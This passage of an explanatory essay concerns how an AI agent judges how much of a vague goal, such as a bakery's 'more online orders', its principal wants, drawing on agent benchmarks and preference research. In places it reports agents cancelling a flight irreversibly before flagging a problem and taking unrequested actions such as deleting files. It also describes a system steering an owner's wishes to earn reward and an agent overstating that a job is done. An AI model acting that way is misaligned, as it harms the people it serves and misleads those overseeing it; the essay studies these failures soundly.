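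Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and moving to the highest only if the first attempt fails a check. Across all the models and benchmarks, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. For GPT-5.6-sol on the command-line tasks, it raised success from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut the cost by 17.4 per cent, though part of the gain probably came from having a second try. The bakery's agent could spend its 300 euros similarly, starting with the order page and buying adverts only if that brings in too few orders. But Sun and colleagues had automatic tests of whether an attempt had succeeded, whereas the agent can count the orders but would have to ask the owner whether 50 is enough.

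## Clarifying questions: evidence from tests of AI agents

The agent could message the bakery owner to find out what it has so far had to guess. But a question takes her time and may delay the work, so the agent needs a way to decide whether to ask.

### What an answer is worth

The usual rule is to compare the expected cost of acting now with the expected cost of acting after the answer, averaged over the answers the principal might give. The difference is the *value of information*, and the agent should ask when

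expected cost without the answer − expected cost with the answer > cost of asking

In the earlier calculation with both clues, a missing order cost 4 euros and an unwanted one cost 1. A fully reliable answer was worth 27.0 euros because it would remove the whole expected cost of aiming for 80. If a missing order instead costs 1 euro and an unwanted one costs 3, the agent aims for 50 and the answer is worth only 7.7 euros.

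If the question takes ten minutes of the owner's time, which she values at 30 euros an hour, asking it costs 5 euros. The agent should ask in both cases, but in the second the expected benefit is only slightly more than the cost.

A question is worth less once the agent has used the clues it already has. In the first case, a reliable answer would have been worth 87 euros before the agent used the budget or the remark about last year. So the agent should read those clues before deciding whether to ask.

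Real answers are less reliable than this. The owner might reply "as many as you can", which needn't mean 200 or more. Many of the new American owners who chose "as large as possible" likewise expected a modest size. Suppose half of owners would give this reply no matter how many they wanted, and the other half would give their real number. The agent would then learn nothing about the owner's level from this reply, and the question would be worth half as much as before.

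Asking can even do harm. If the agent took "as many as you can" literally and aimed for 200 each time it heard that, the expected cost in the first case would rise from 27 euros to 71, more than if it had not asked.

An owner may also give a definite number that is wrong, perhaps because she hasn't thought about what the orders would cost. The last row below covers the case where she gives her real level 80 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other two at random.

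| Kind of answer | Value if a missing order costs 4 and an unwanted one 1 | Value if a missing order costs 1 and an unwanted one 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always her real number | 27.0 euros | 7.7 euros |
| "As many as you can" from half of owners, the real number from the rest | 13.5 euros | 3.8 euros |
| A number that is right 80 per cent of the time | 15.9 euros | 0 euros |

Asking has zero value here because the owner's answer, though usually right, would not change the agent's target. If she says 80, the probability that she wants 50 falls from 0.775 to 0.31. But when unwanted orders are three times as bad as missing ones, the agent should aim above 50 only if that probability is below 0.25, so it would still aim for 50.

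### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent can't apply this rule unless it notices that the request leaves something open. Several tests from 2026 suggest that agents often don't.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To see what people leave out of their queries, they collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who kept rewording their questions until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or place (45 per cent), followed by technical terms (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent).

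Wen and colleagues then used a language model to remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They scored each report against what the full question had asked for. In one case, they removed the words showing that a question about a drug concerned bleeding after a tonsillectomy. The agent's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing all three kinds at once lowered scores on the largest benchmark by 60 to 65 per cent. The reports' citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little warning that the report answered a different question.

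The agents rarely asked what the user meant. These are their responses to the fully stripped questions in that benchmark:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents' instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete, so an agent told to look for gaps would probably ask more often. Instructions may also have affected the results of *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, the study of hidden planning goals described earlier. No model in that study asked a question unprompted, but the models had been instructed to name the goals. When they were instructed to ask first in a second experiment, their answers improved greatly on some of the tasks.

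An agent can state an assumption as a compromise between asking and guessing. In the research test, reports with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the worst gaps. If so, the assumptions may not have caused the loss. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. A bakery owner who reads "I'm aiming for about 80 a week" can object before the agent buys any adverts.

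An agent could catch every gap in a request by asking about everything, so a good test also needs requests that require no question. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was complete, and the other contained a single change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail. An agent passed a pair only if it did the first task and held back on the second, by refusing or asking for clarification, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

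The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6 per cent of the complete tasks correctly, but only 59.1 per cent of the tasks where they should have held back. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did best when a necessary detail was missing, with 69.4 per cent, but scored only 33.3 per cent when the request could mean more than one action. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. However, models that were better at doing tasks weren't reliably better at holding back when they should, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

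Information is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm, so the agent should then be more willing to ask. But the models held back about as often on tasks that would change something, such as sending a message or deleting a file (58.5 per cent), as on tasks that only called for a report (61.8 per cent). The comparison is rough because some changes are harmless, but it suggests that the models took little account of how much harm a mistake would do. The bakery's agent might be as ready to sign a year's delivery contract without asking as to write a summary of last month's orders.

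### Teaching an agent when to ask and what to ask

Simply inviting a model to ask questions doesn't work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as a request for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. With a standard prompt that let it choose whether to ask, the model asked for clarification on 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones. After training on example conversations, it never asked.

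Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards in a further round of training. One concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one, and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for correctly leaving a clear question alone. The other reward concerns how to ask, and depends on how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

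A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, supplies these probabilities. After training, the model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Its answer score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

That is a large improvement, but the remaining errors would still annoy people. Only about 16 per cent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions would go to users whose request was already clear.

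Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, for agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings. A small second model watches the agent work and can ask the user a question after any step. Its reward is the change in the log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal. The reward is zero if it doesn't ask, so a question that only adds clutter earns less than not asking. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model that wasn't trained for this role asked 2.6 questions per task and didn't improve success.

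The improvement is small partly because the agents were bad at the tasks. One of them succeeded only 18 per cent of the time even when it was given the user's full goal at the start, so perfect questions could hardly have helped it more than the trained model did.

Both methods reward information, which isn't the same as value to the user. In the zero case in the bakery table, an owner who wanted 80 orders and said so would raise the agent's probability for 80 from 0.22 to 0.69. Either method would reward the question, even though the agent would still aim for 50. A reward for the bakery's agent should instead measure how much the answer lowers the expected cost of its choice.

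An agent also needs to know what it is unsure about. The bakery's agent could be confident that adverts will bring in customers but have no idea how many the owner wants. If it reports only one confidence score, nobody can tell which doubt caused a low score. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at every step, one for confidence in its next action and one for doubt about the request. The doubt score runs from 0, for a request with one correct reading, to 1, for a request that lacks critical details. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask a clarifying question.

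Matsnev tested this with five models on a shopping task and a household task, after making half the requests incomplete. His score combined the share of an agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. On the household task, agents that reported two numbers scored 73 per cent higher than agents that reported a single confidence number. Results varied widely between models, though. On the shopping task, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.15. Reporting the extra number may also have distracted the agents, since their average success rate across all the tasks fell from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent.

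A fixed cut-off of 0.5 doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The bakery's agent could act despite a good deal of doubt if a wrong guess would mean one week of unnecessary adverts, but even a little doubt should be enough to make it ask if a wrong guess would mean a new oven. Matsnev found no single cut-off that was best for every model and task, even without differences in how serious the mistakes were.

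### How many questions

The cost of asking adds up even when the questions are useful. At 5 euros each, five questions would cost the bakery owner 25 euros, which is nearly all that a perfect answer about the number of orders is worth to her in the more favourable case. In the other case, even two questions would cost more than that answer is worth.

Asking fewer questions can work just as well, according to a study of software repair by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026). They removed information from bug reports, such as error messages or steps to reproduce the bug. A separate model could question a simulated user before the repair agent started work. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to avoid questions that the report already answered, that would suit any report, or that the user couldn't answer. The training also favoured asking for information that an earlier analysis had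 found made repairs more likely to succeed.

| Source of the questions | Faults repaired | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report given from the start | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by three repairs on a test of 250 faults, so the two models did about equally well. The difference in the number of questions they asked is the more useful result.

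Extra questions also failed to help in a separate comparison, where success levelled off as the number of questions rose and the share with answers fell. In the customer-service test, success peaked at a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose. Deng and colleagues think the extra exchanges distract the agent from the task. Too many questions can therefore harm the work as well as annoy the user.

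It also matters whether the user is likely to know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could look up or observe. For example, "Which Python version?" is easier to answer than "What is the optimal version?" Similarly, the bakery owner may struggle to name the ideal number of orders, but she probably knows how many boxes she can pack before the shop opens. Her answer would give the agent her ceiling, and perhaps her level too if packing is her main worry.

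### A hidden fact and a hidden amount

Most of these tests remove a fact that has one right answer, such as the year the user wants a figure for or the version of Python the software runs on. Matsnev removes words such as "black" or "leather" from shopping requests but keeps the price limit, which is the only amount in his description of them. None of the tests described here separately measures how well an agent works out a hidden amount, standard of quality or level of effort.

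Two tests come fairly close to measuring whether agents ask how much of a goal someone wants. In one, Wen and colleagues removed preferences from research questions, including how deep the answer should go. This usually did less harm than removing scope or technical terms, and the agents asked the user a question in at most 2.1 per cent of these cases. But the preferences also included format, audience and criteria, and the results don't show what happened when only the depth was missing.

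The other is an older benchmark of vague tasks, from *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024). Its main example is a request for "the best yoga class in my city". The assistant asks what "best" means and suggests a class with four stars or more, and the user replies that five stars would be ideal. The exchange turns "best" into a specific level, as the bakery's agent needs to do with "more". However, the example is about standards for a single class, and language models wrote both sides of the conversation. Qian and colleagues also rate the meaning of "best" as less important than the name of the city, because nobody can search for a class without knowing where to look.

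That difference in importance suggests that agents would do worse with amounts. A missing city stops the work, so the agent has to notice it sooner or later. But an agent asked for "more online orders" can fix the order page, buy adverts and report success without ever finding out that it was aiming at the wrong number.

The simulated users are another reason for caution, since most of them had the complete request in front of them. A real owner may not have a number in mind and may make one up when asked. But amounts are easier in one respect, because a slightly wrong amount still gives the owner most of what they wanted.

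### Ways to ask how much

The most direct question is "How many orders a week would be enough?" The owner can answer in a few seconds if she already has a threshold in mind. But "enough" could mean the least she would accept or the amount that would please her. As in the earlier investment experiment, the agent could ask separately what number would disappoint her and what number would make her feel the job was done.

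The agent should also ask for a number of orders instead of a percentage, because the same percentage rise in total sales can mean very different numbers of online orders, as the two priors from the UK survey showed.

Alternatively, the agent can ask whether to stop. The simplest way is to bring orders up to 50 and then ask, "Shall I carry on?" If the owner says no, the agent knows her level. If she says yes, it aims for 80, and the only remaining risk is that she wants 200. If she answers reliably, this question is worth 23.3 euros when missing orders are the costlier mistake, compared with 27.0 for her exact number. When unwanted orders are costlier, it is worth 6.7 euros, compared with 7.7. A yes or no therefore provides most of the value of an exact number and takes her much less effort.

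The drawback is that her answer depends on how much time, effort or money the next step would take, as it did for the students in the search experiment. The agent should therefore state this when it asks, and record it with her answer.

A choice among priced plans puts the costs first. Using the advertising prices from earlier, the agent could write:

> A better order page should get you to about 50 orders a week at no cost. Getting to 80 would cost about 300 euros in adverts. Getting to 200 would cost about 1,500 euros, and you would need more help in the kitchen. Which is closest to what you had in mind, or were you thinking of another number?

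This suits an owner who doesn't know what adverts cost, because she can answer without guessing. She is also less likely to reply "as many as you can", since she can see what that would involve.

But the plans limit what the bakery owner can say, as the two statements in the American survey limited new owners. If she wants 100 orders, she may pick 80 because it's the nearest, so the agent should always let her give another number. The other plans may also influence her choice, and she would probably be less inclined to pick 80 if they were 150 and 400.

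The agent tests don't compare these formats, so the choice between them must rely on reasoning and on surveys done for other purposes. For the bakery, the priced plans seem the best single question, because the owner's main difficulty is probably not knowing the prices. For an experienced marketing manager who already has a target in mind, asking for the number would be quicker and probably just as accurate.

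### Before starting or after the first results

The agent could ask as soon as it gets the request or wait until it has some results. In the software study, it asks all its questions before starting the repair, while in the customer-service test it asks after it has taken a step and seen the outcome.

At the bakery, the agent loses little by taking the first steps before it asks, since they are the same at every level. By then it knows what an extra order costs and can put that figure in the question instead of an estimate. After a few weeks of packing extra boxes, the owner also has a better idea of what 80 would be like. If this makes a number that was right 80 per cent of the time fully reliable, the value of asking rises from 15.9 to 27.0 euros in the first case and from zero to 7.7 euros in the second.

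However, the agent must ask before it does anything it can't undo. Seven of the models in the AGENTABSTAIN test cancelled a passenger's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues note that this can leave the passenger without a flight. The bakery's agent would make the same mistake if it signed the delivery contract and then asked whether 50 orders might be enough.

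An agent also has reasons to ask early. If the owner wants 200 orders, she may need months to buy an oven and hire somebody, so she would want to start now. She is also at her keyboard when she makes the request, whereas a question three weeks later may interrupt her morning baking.

A sensible compromise is for the agent to send the three priced plans at the start, say the prices are rough, and begin on the order page without waiting for a reply. If she names a number, that is the target. If she replies "as many as you can" or doesn't reply, the agent can bring orders up to about 50 and ask again with real prices before it spends anything on adverts.

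## People with no settled amount in mind: evidence from laboratory experiments

Showing an owner plans with prices helps if she has a number of orders in mind, or would recognise it once she saw the costs. But the bakery owner may have no such number. She may have typed "more online orders" after a quiet week without considering whether she wanted 50 or 80.

### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think this state is common. Paul Slovic's 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference* reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than report one they already hold. The owner may have wanted 80 orders before anyone asked, in which case she can report that amount with some error, as she could her body temperature. But if she constructs the wish when asked, there is no amount to report until she answers.

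The main evidence is that people contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

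Slovic argues that people pay more attention to the amounts they could win when they price a bet, because a price is also an amount of money, and more attention to the chances of winning when they choose between bets. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41 per cent of cases with cash prizes to 24 per cent with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and tried to eliminate the reversals. They tested 13 possible objections, including that psychologists had run the studies, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers did eventually eliminate them in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a bakery owner has when she asks once for more orders.

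She might therefore say "100" when the agent asks about orders, but reject everything above 60 when it asks how early she is willing to start work. If the agent averaged the two and aimed for 80, it would be treating them as inaccurate readings of a single number that may not exist.

### The social security experiment

If people construct their answers, irrelevant details could affect them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) using *anchors*, numbers that people consider before giving one of their own. They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their US social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. Any of these answers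 could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

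Students with high digits offered 2 to 3.5 times as much as students with low ones. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard more than the trackball, and the rare wine more than the average one. They seemed to know which product was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable values. A student might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine. She would refuse to pay $40, but her preferences don't determine whether she should accept $25. If she accepts it, for whatever reason, she treats that answer as a precedent and prices the rare wine above $25. Her later answers are consistent with each other even though the first was partly arbitrary.

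In further experiments, researchers paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. The participants heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. Those who had considered an offer of 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents demanded about 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds. In another experiment, participants considered three anchors in succession, each with a different noise, and the first anchor had more influence than the last. Those who began at 10 cents and ended at 90 wanted 45 cents for the last noise, whereas those who began at 90 and ended at 10 wanted 63.

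### How well the result has held up

Laboratory replications have found smaller effects. In 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, had students in Los Angeles value similar goods after drawing a random number. When students named selling prices, the correlation between the number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across the goods, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. When another group named buying prices, as the original students had, the correlations were all close to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues also found no effect for simple gambles. They changed some of the goods and moved the study from a classroom to a laboratory, and they accept that such changes might explain the difference, which would mean the original effect is less general than it seemed.

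Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The higher anchor raised the average price by 29 per cent, from about 20 cents to 25, compared with 50 per cent in the original. The difference was not statistically significant, though Maniadis and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one small experiment.

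Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) thought even that was too pessimistic. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, they responded to an early version of the paper and pointed out that the data were too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so if an anchor doubled someone's price from 3 cents to 6, rounding both to 5 would hide the change. They also reported that another team had successfully repeated the shopping experiment with real decisions.

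*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest summary of the subject, is a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from studies of many kinds of judgement. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers 0.825 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one, and the effect was still large after a correction for publication bias. But there was evidence that it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, or when participants have an incentive to answer well. The social security experiment had both features, so its threefold differences are probably not typical of the effect of a random number.

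However, the owner has a better reason to follow the agent's "80?" than a student has to follow a random identity number, because she will assume that the agent has looked at her accounts and the price of adverts. Some of that influence is reasonable, because the agent may well know more than she does about what is achievable. But the case for constructed preferences doesn't depend on random anchors, since the casino reversals persisted when sceptics deliberately tried to remove them.

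### What a "yes" is worth

An owner with no settled threshold has no hidden number for the agent to estimate. The posterior calculated earlier can at best predict how she would answer a particular question.

This makes her agreement weaker evidence that she already wanted that amount. Suppose the agent asks a hundred owners, "Shall I aim for 80?" Half have a settled threshold, and 22 per cent of those want 80, as in that posterior. Those 11 owners accept, and the other 39 correct the agent. The fifty owners with no threshold also accept, as they would any figure between 50 and 120. The agent therefore gets 61 acceptances, but only 11 come from people who wanted 80 before it asked.

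If the agent suggests 80 and then writes "owner wants 80" in its notes, next year's agent will mistake the suggestion for the owner's wish. A better note would be "80, suggested by the agent, accepted without comment".

Consistency is a poor test of whether she had a number in mind, because someone who has said 80 once will probably remember it and say it again. Asking her business partner doesn't help much if he has read the same message. When Ariely and colleagues had groups of students bid against each other to hear the noise, the bids within each group drew closer together, but groups with different anchors stayed apart. The agent can learn more by asking indirectly, for example by asking her a week later about packing time. If one answer implies 60 orders and the other implies 100, she probably hasn't settled on an amount.

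The agent can still use facts such as the oven's limit and the money and work each plan takes. The owner may also have firm views on some comparisons, as the students did about the two wines. She might be sure that she would give up twenty orders a week to keep her Saturdays free, even if she doesn't know how many orders would be enough.

### Letting a level form

Some decision methods don't require people to know their levels at the start. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed *aspiration adaptation theory* for people who have several goals and no fixed rate for trading one against another. The person begins with a level for each goal. If she can reach all of them, she picks the most urgent goal whose level she can still raise, and raises it by one step. If she can't, she lowers the level by one step on the goal where she minds this least, which Selten called the *retreat variable*.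 She stops when she can reach all the levels and can't raise any of them further.

The *reference point method*, which the Polish systems researcher Andrzej Wierzbicki set out in 1980, uses a computer to show a person what is feasible. She names the result she would like on every goal, and these results together form the reference point. The computer finds a feasible plan close to it, usually with a few neighbouring plans. After looking at them, she revises her reference point.

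Suppose the bakery owner wants 90 orders a week for no more than 6 extra staff hours (all figures here are invented). The agent knows roughly how many hours each number of orders would take. To compare plans, it counts every ten orders below her target, or every three hours over her limit, as one unit. Each plan then has two misses, one in orders and one in hours, and the agent looks for the plan whose larger miss is smallest.

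| Orders a week | Extra staff hours | Miss on orders | Miss on hours | Larger miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 70 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 80 | 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent tells her that 90 orders would take 15 hours, and that the closest plan is 80 orders in 10 hours. It also shows her a plan for 70 orders in 6 hours. She realises that 10 hours would mean hiring somebody for Saturdays, which she doesn't want, so she changes her wish to 70 orders and 6 hours. That is feasible, so the round ends with a level she may not have had in mind when it began.

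On Selten's account, the result depends on which goal she would rather compromise on. If she compromises on orders, she lowers her target from 90 to 80 and then to 70, where 6 hours are enough. If she compromises on hours, she keeps the target of 90 orders and accepts 15 hours. An agent could therefore ask her which goal she would rather compromise on. That is probably easier to answer than how much of each she wants.

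In its usual form, the reference point method has a drawback for someone who wants only enough, because it doesn't stop at a target that is easy to reach. If the owner had asked for 60 orders and allowed 6 hours, it would look for a plan that beat both figures, such as 65 orders for about four and a half hours, even though she could have had 60 orders for only 3 hours. The agent should mention the larger plan but shouldn't assume she wants to spend the extra time.

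### Levels that nobody can reach

In that example, the agent could say at once that the wish was out of reach. Often it will find out only by trying. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study what happens when a simple program pursues a level that no option can meet. The program chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of success, and scores each one as

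score = share of past tries spent on the option × (its average result − the level)

The program then picks the option with the highest score. If one option is above the level, its score is positive and rises with its share of the tries, so the program tends to stay with it. If every option is below the level, all the scores are negative, and an option the program has hardly tried has a score close to zero, so the program keeps returning to the options it has tried least.

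Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options and a target that required success every time. The program never settled on one option, and its losses relative to the best option grew at a constant rate. A bakery's AI agent with a fixed target of 200 orders might similarly keep switching between adverts, leaflets and delivery platforms, paying for each new trial.

The losses were lower when the program reduced its level in the light of the evidence. With two options, the rule for the new level is

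new level = *b* + (*b* − *r*) × *τ* ÷ (1 − *τ*), where *τ* = exp(−*n* × *D*)

Here *b* is the success rate of the option that has done better so far, *r* is the success rate of the other option, and *n* is the number of times the program has tried the other option. *D* measures how badly the other option's results fit the assumption that it is really as good as the better one. If the formula gives a number above the original level, the program keeps the original level.

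Suppose the owner hopes that 70 per cent of the people she contacts will order. Letters to old customers succeed 30 per cent of the time, and leaflets succeed 20 per cent of the time. After 10 leaflets the rule lowers the level only to 64 per cent, because leaflets could still prove better than they look. If the rates stay the same, the level is 34 per cent after 50 leaflets and 31 per cent after 100. It falls towards the success rate of the best method known so far as the alternatives become less promising.

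This evidence comes from simulations in which the chances of success never changed. They also measured the program's loss against the best option, which is a maximiser's standard. The rule finds the most that the agent can expect from its current methods, but the owner might be content with less or might prefer to try something new.

The bakery's agent also should not apply the rule to her target without telling her. Her aspiration level may fall, as Simon observed, but she may decide to buy a second oven. The agent can use the calculation to recognise that letters and leaflets will not get her to 200, then stop spending and show her the results.

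### Steps, menus and provisional levels

If an owner has no settled amount in mind, the agent could work in small, reversible steps, offer her several plans and describe their consequences, or adopt a provisional amount with an expiry date. No experiment described here compares the three, so the choice depends mainly on the downsides each would have for her and what it would let her learn.

In staged delivery, the agent asks "Shall I carry on?" after every step instead of only at 50 orders. Each step has to be easy to reverse, so the agent would buy adverts by the week. The owner tries each level before agreeing to the next. At 5 euros a check, going from 40 to 80 orders in steps of ten costs her 20 euros. Steps of twenty would halve that but increase the risk of going past the point where she would have stopped.

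A menu takes only one exchange, and it is the better choice when the steps can't be small, as when she would have to buy a whole oven. But she has to imagine what 80 orders would be like instead of trying it, and the casino experiment suggests that what she notices will depend partly on how the agent describes the plans. The menu should list staff hours and early starts as well as prices, because listing only prices could lead her to think mostly about money.

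A provisional level suits an owner who doesn't want to discuss the matter. The agent might write, "I'll work towards 60 a week until 30 November and spend no more than 100 euros. After that I'll stop buying adverts unless you tell me to carry on." If the level instead renews automatically when she doesn't reply, an amount the agent made up in October can become the permanent target.

For the bakery, staged delivery seems best up to about 80 orders, because the early measures are cheap and easy to undo. The agent should switch to a menu of options before committing to anything like an oven or a long contract, and use a provisional level if she stops replying.

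### Steering the owner

The objection to all of these is that the agent influences the wish it is supposed to serve. Micah Carroll and colleagues examined the general problem in 2024. Common ways of training AI systems on human preferences assume the preferences stay fixed. If a system can change them, it may earn a higher reward by making people easier to satisfy. For example, if its makers judge an agent by whether the shop owner is happy at the end of the month, the agent could tell her on the first day that 50 orders would be excellent for a shop of her size.

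Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either left room for unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. An agent can often guard against its own influence by checking the result against what the person wanted at the start. The bakery case is especially awkward because the owner initially had no amount in mind.

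In a later paper, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and others argued that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of aiming only to satisfy preferences. For an agent that buys adverts, such standards could resemble what people expect of a good accountant. The agent would say where a figure came from and disclose whether anyone earns more when the owner spends more. These disclosures don't remove the influence on the owner, but they make it easier for her to notice and resist.

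Each policy can also influence her choice in a different way. With staged delivery, every step looks small beside the last, and she could reach 90 orders without asking whether a shop that used to have 40 should be that busy. The agent can reduce this risk by comparing each new step with the original 40 and giving the total cost so far. A provisional level can influence her because leaving it alone takes no effort, which is another reason for it to expire.

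When the agent offers a menu, its choice of plans matters, and so do choices she can't see. In the reference point example, the agent treated ten orders as equal to three staff hours. If it had used one and a half hours instead, the closest plan would have been 70 orders, and 80 would have appeared only as an alternative. The agent should therefore tell her which scale it used. It is also safer to ask what she would like before showing any plans, because the noise experiments suggest that the first number can have a lasting effect.

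A company that runs such agents for many shops could measure how much the agents steer people. It could select shops where 60 and 100 orders are both reasonable figures, then randomly assign half of the agents to mention 60 in their opening message and the other half to mention 100. If the owners then settled on averages of 66 and 84, their answers would differ by 18 orders, nearly half of the 40-order difference between the suggestions. The company could repeat the comparison with agents that mention no number until the owner has given one, and see how much the gap shrinks.

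## Guessing too high or too low: evidence from tests and incidents

Even a careful agent will sometimes aim too high or too low when it estimates what the bakery owner wants. The newsvendor rule weighs those errors by *u*, the cost of each missing order, and *o*, the cost of each unwanted one. The examples so far used invented values for both, but a real agent has to work out what would happen after each kind of mistake.

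### What makes each error costly

Guessing wrong can cause other harms besides wasted adverts and lost profit. If the agent aims too high, the owner's staff may have to work late, and she may be stuck with a delivery contract or lease she would never have chosen. If it aims too low, she has to spend time asking again.

Either mistake costs more the longer it lasts. Suppose the owner loses 2 euros of profit a week for each missing order and spends 1 euro a week on each unwanted one. Then *u* is 2 euros times the number of weeks before somebody corrects the shortfall, and *o* is 1 euro times the number of weeks before the spending stops. The table uses the earlier posterior, based on both clues, which gave 50 orders a probability of 0.775 and 80 orders 0.217.

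| How long each mistake would last | *u* | *o* | Critical fractile | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall 2 weeks, unneeded adverts 1 week | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Shortfall 2 weeks, unneeded adverts 2 weeks | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 50 |
| Shortfall 26 weeks, unneeded adverts 2 weeks | 52 | 2 | 0.96 | 80 |
| Shortfall 2 weeks, unneeded contract 52 weeks | 4 | 52 | 0.07 | 50 |

The target falls from 80 to 50 if unneeded adverts are left running for a second week, and rises again if a shortfall goes unnoticed for half a year.

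Overshoot is usually harder to undo than a shortfall, which favours starting low. An agent that stopped at 50 orders a week can carry on to 80 next month, but it can't take back a year's contract it has signed. A shortfall can also be permanent, however. If the owner wanted 80 orders a week for Christmas, she can't make up the difference in January.

It also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. The owner will see an advertising bill but not the orders that never arrived. If the agent reports that orders are up by 25 per cent and the job is done, she may assume 50 orders was the most the shop could get.

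Some of the harm may fall on other people. A campaign for 200 orders could mean unsolicited emails to 2,000 people and delivery vans outside the neighbours' windows at six in the morning. An agent that counts only the harm to the owner will underestimate *o*. It could add the harm to others, but it would have to guess how much weight that harm deserves. A fixed limit, such as one email per customer per month, may be safer.

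In some jobs, guessing too low is clearly the worse error. Suppose the bakery has sold walnut bread without an allergen label, and the owner tells the agent to "let customers know". An unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds, but a missing one could put a customer in hospital, so the agent should warn everyone who might have bought the bread. Checking for faults is often similar, because checking one more item takes little effort and missing a serious fault can do a lot of harm.

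### Agents that do more than the user asked

Most tests of excess involve coding agents, which write software and can run commands on a user's computer. These tests count *unrequested actions*, such as deleting an extra file. Overshoot is slightly different, because the agent does too much of something it was asked to do, such as winning 200 orders for an owner who wanted 50. But both mistakes can come from failing to work out where the principal would want the agent to stop.

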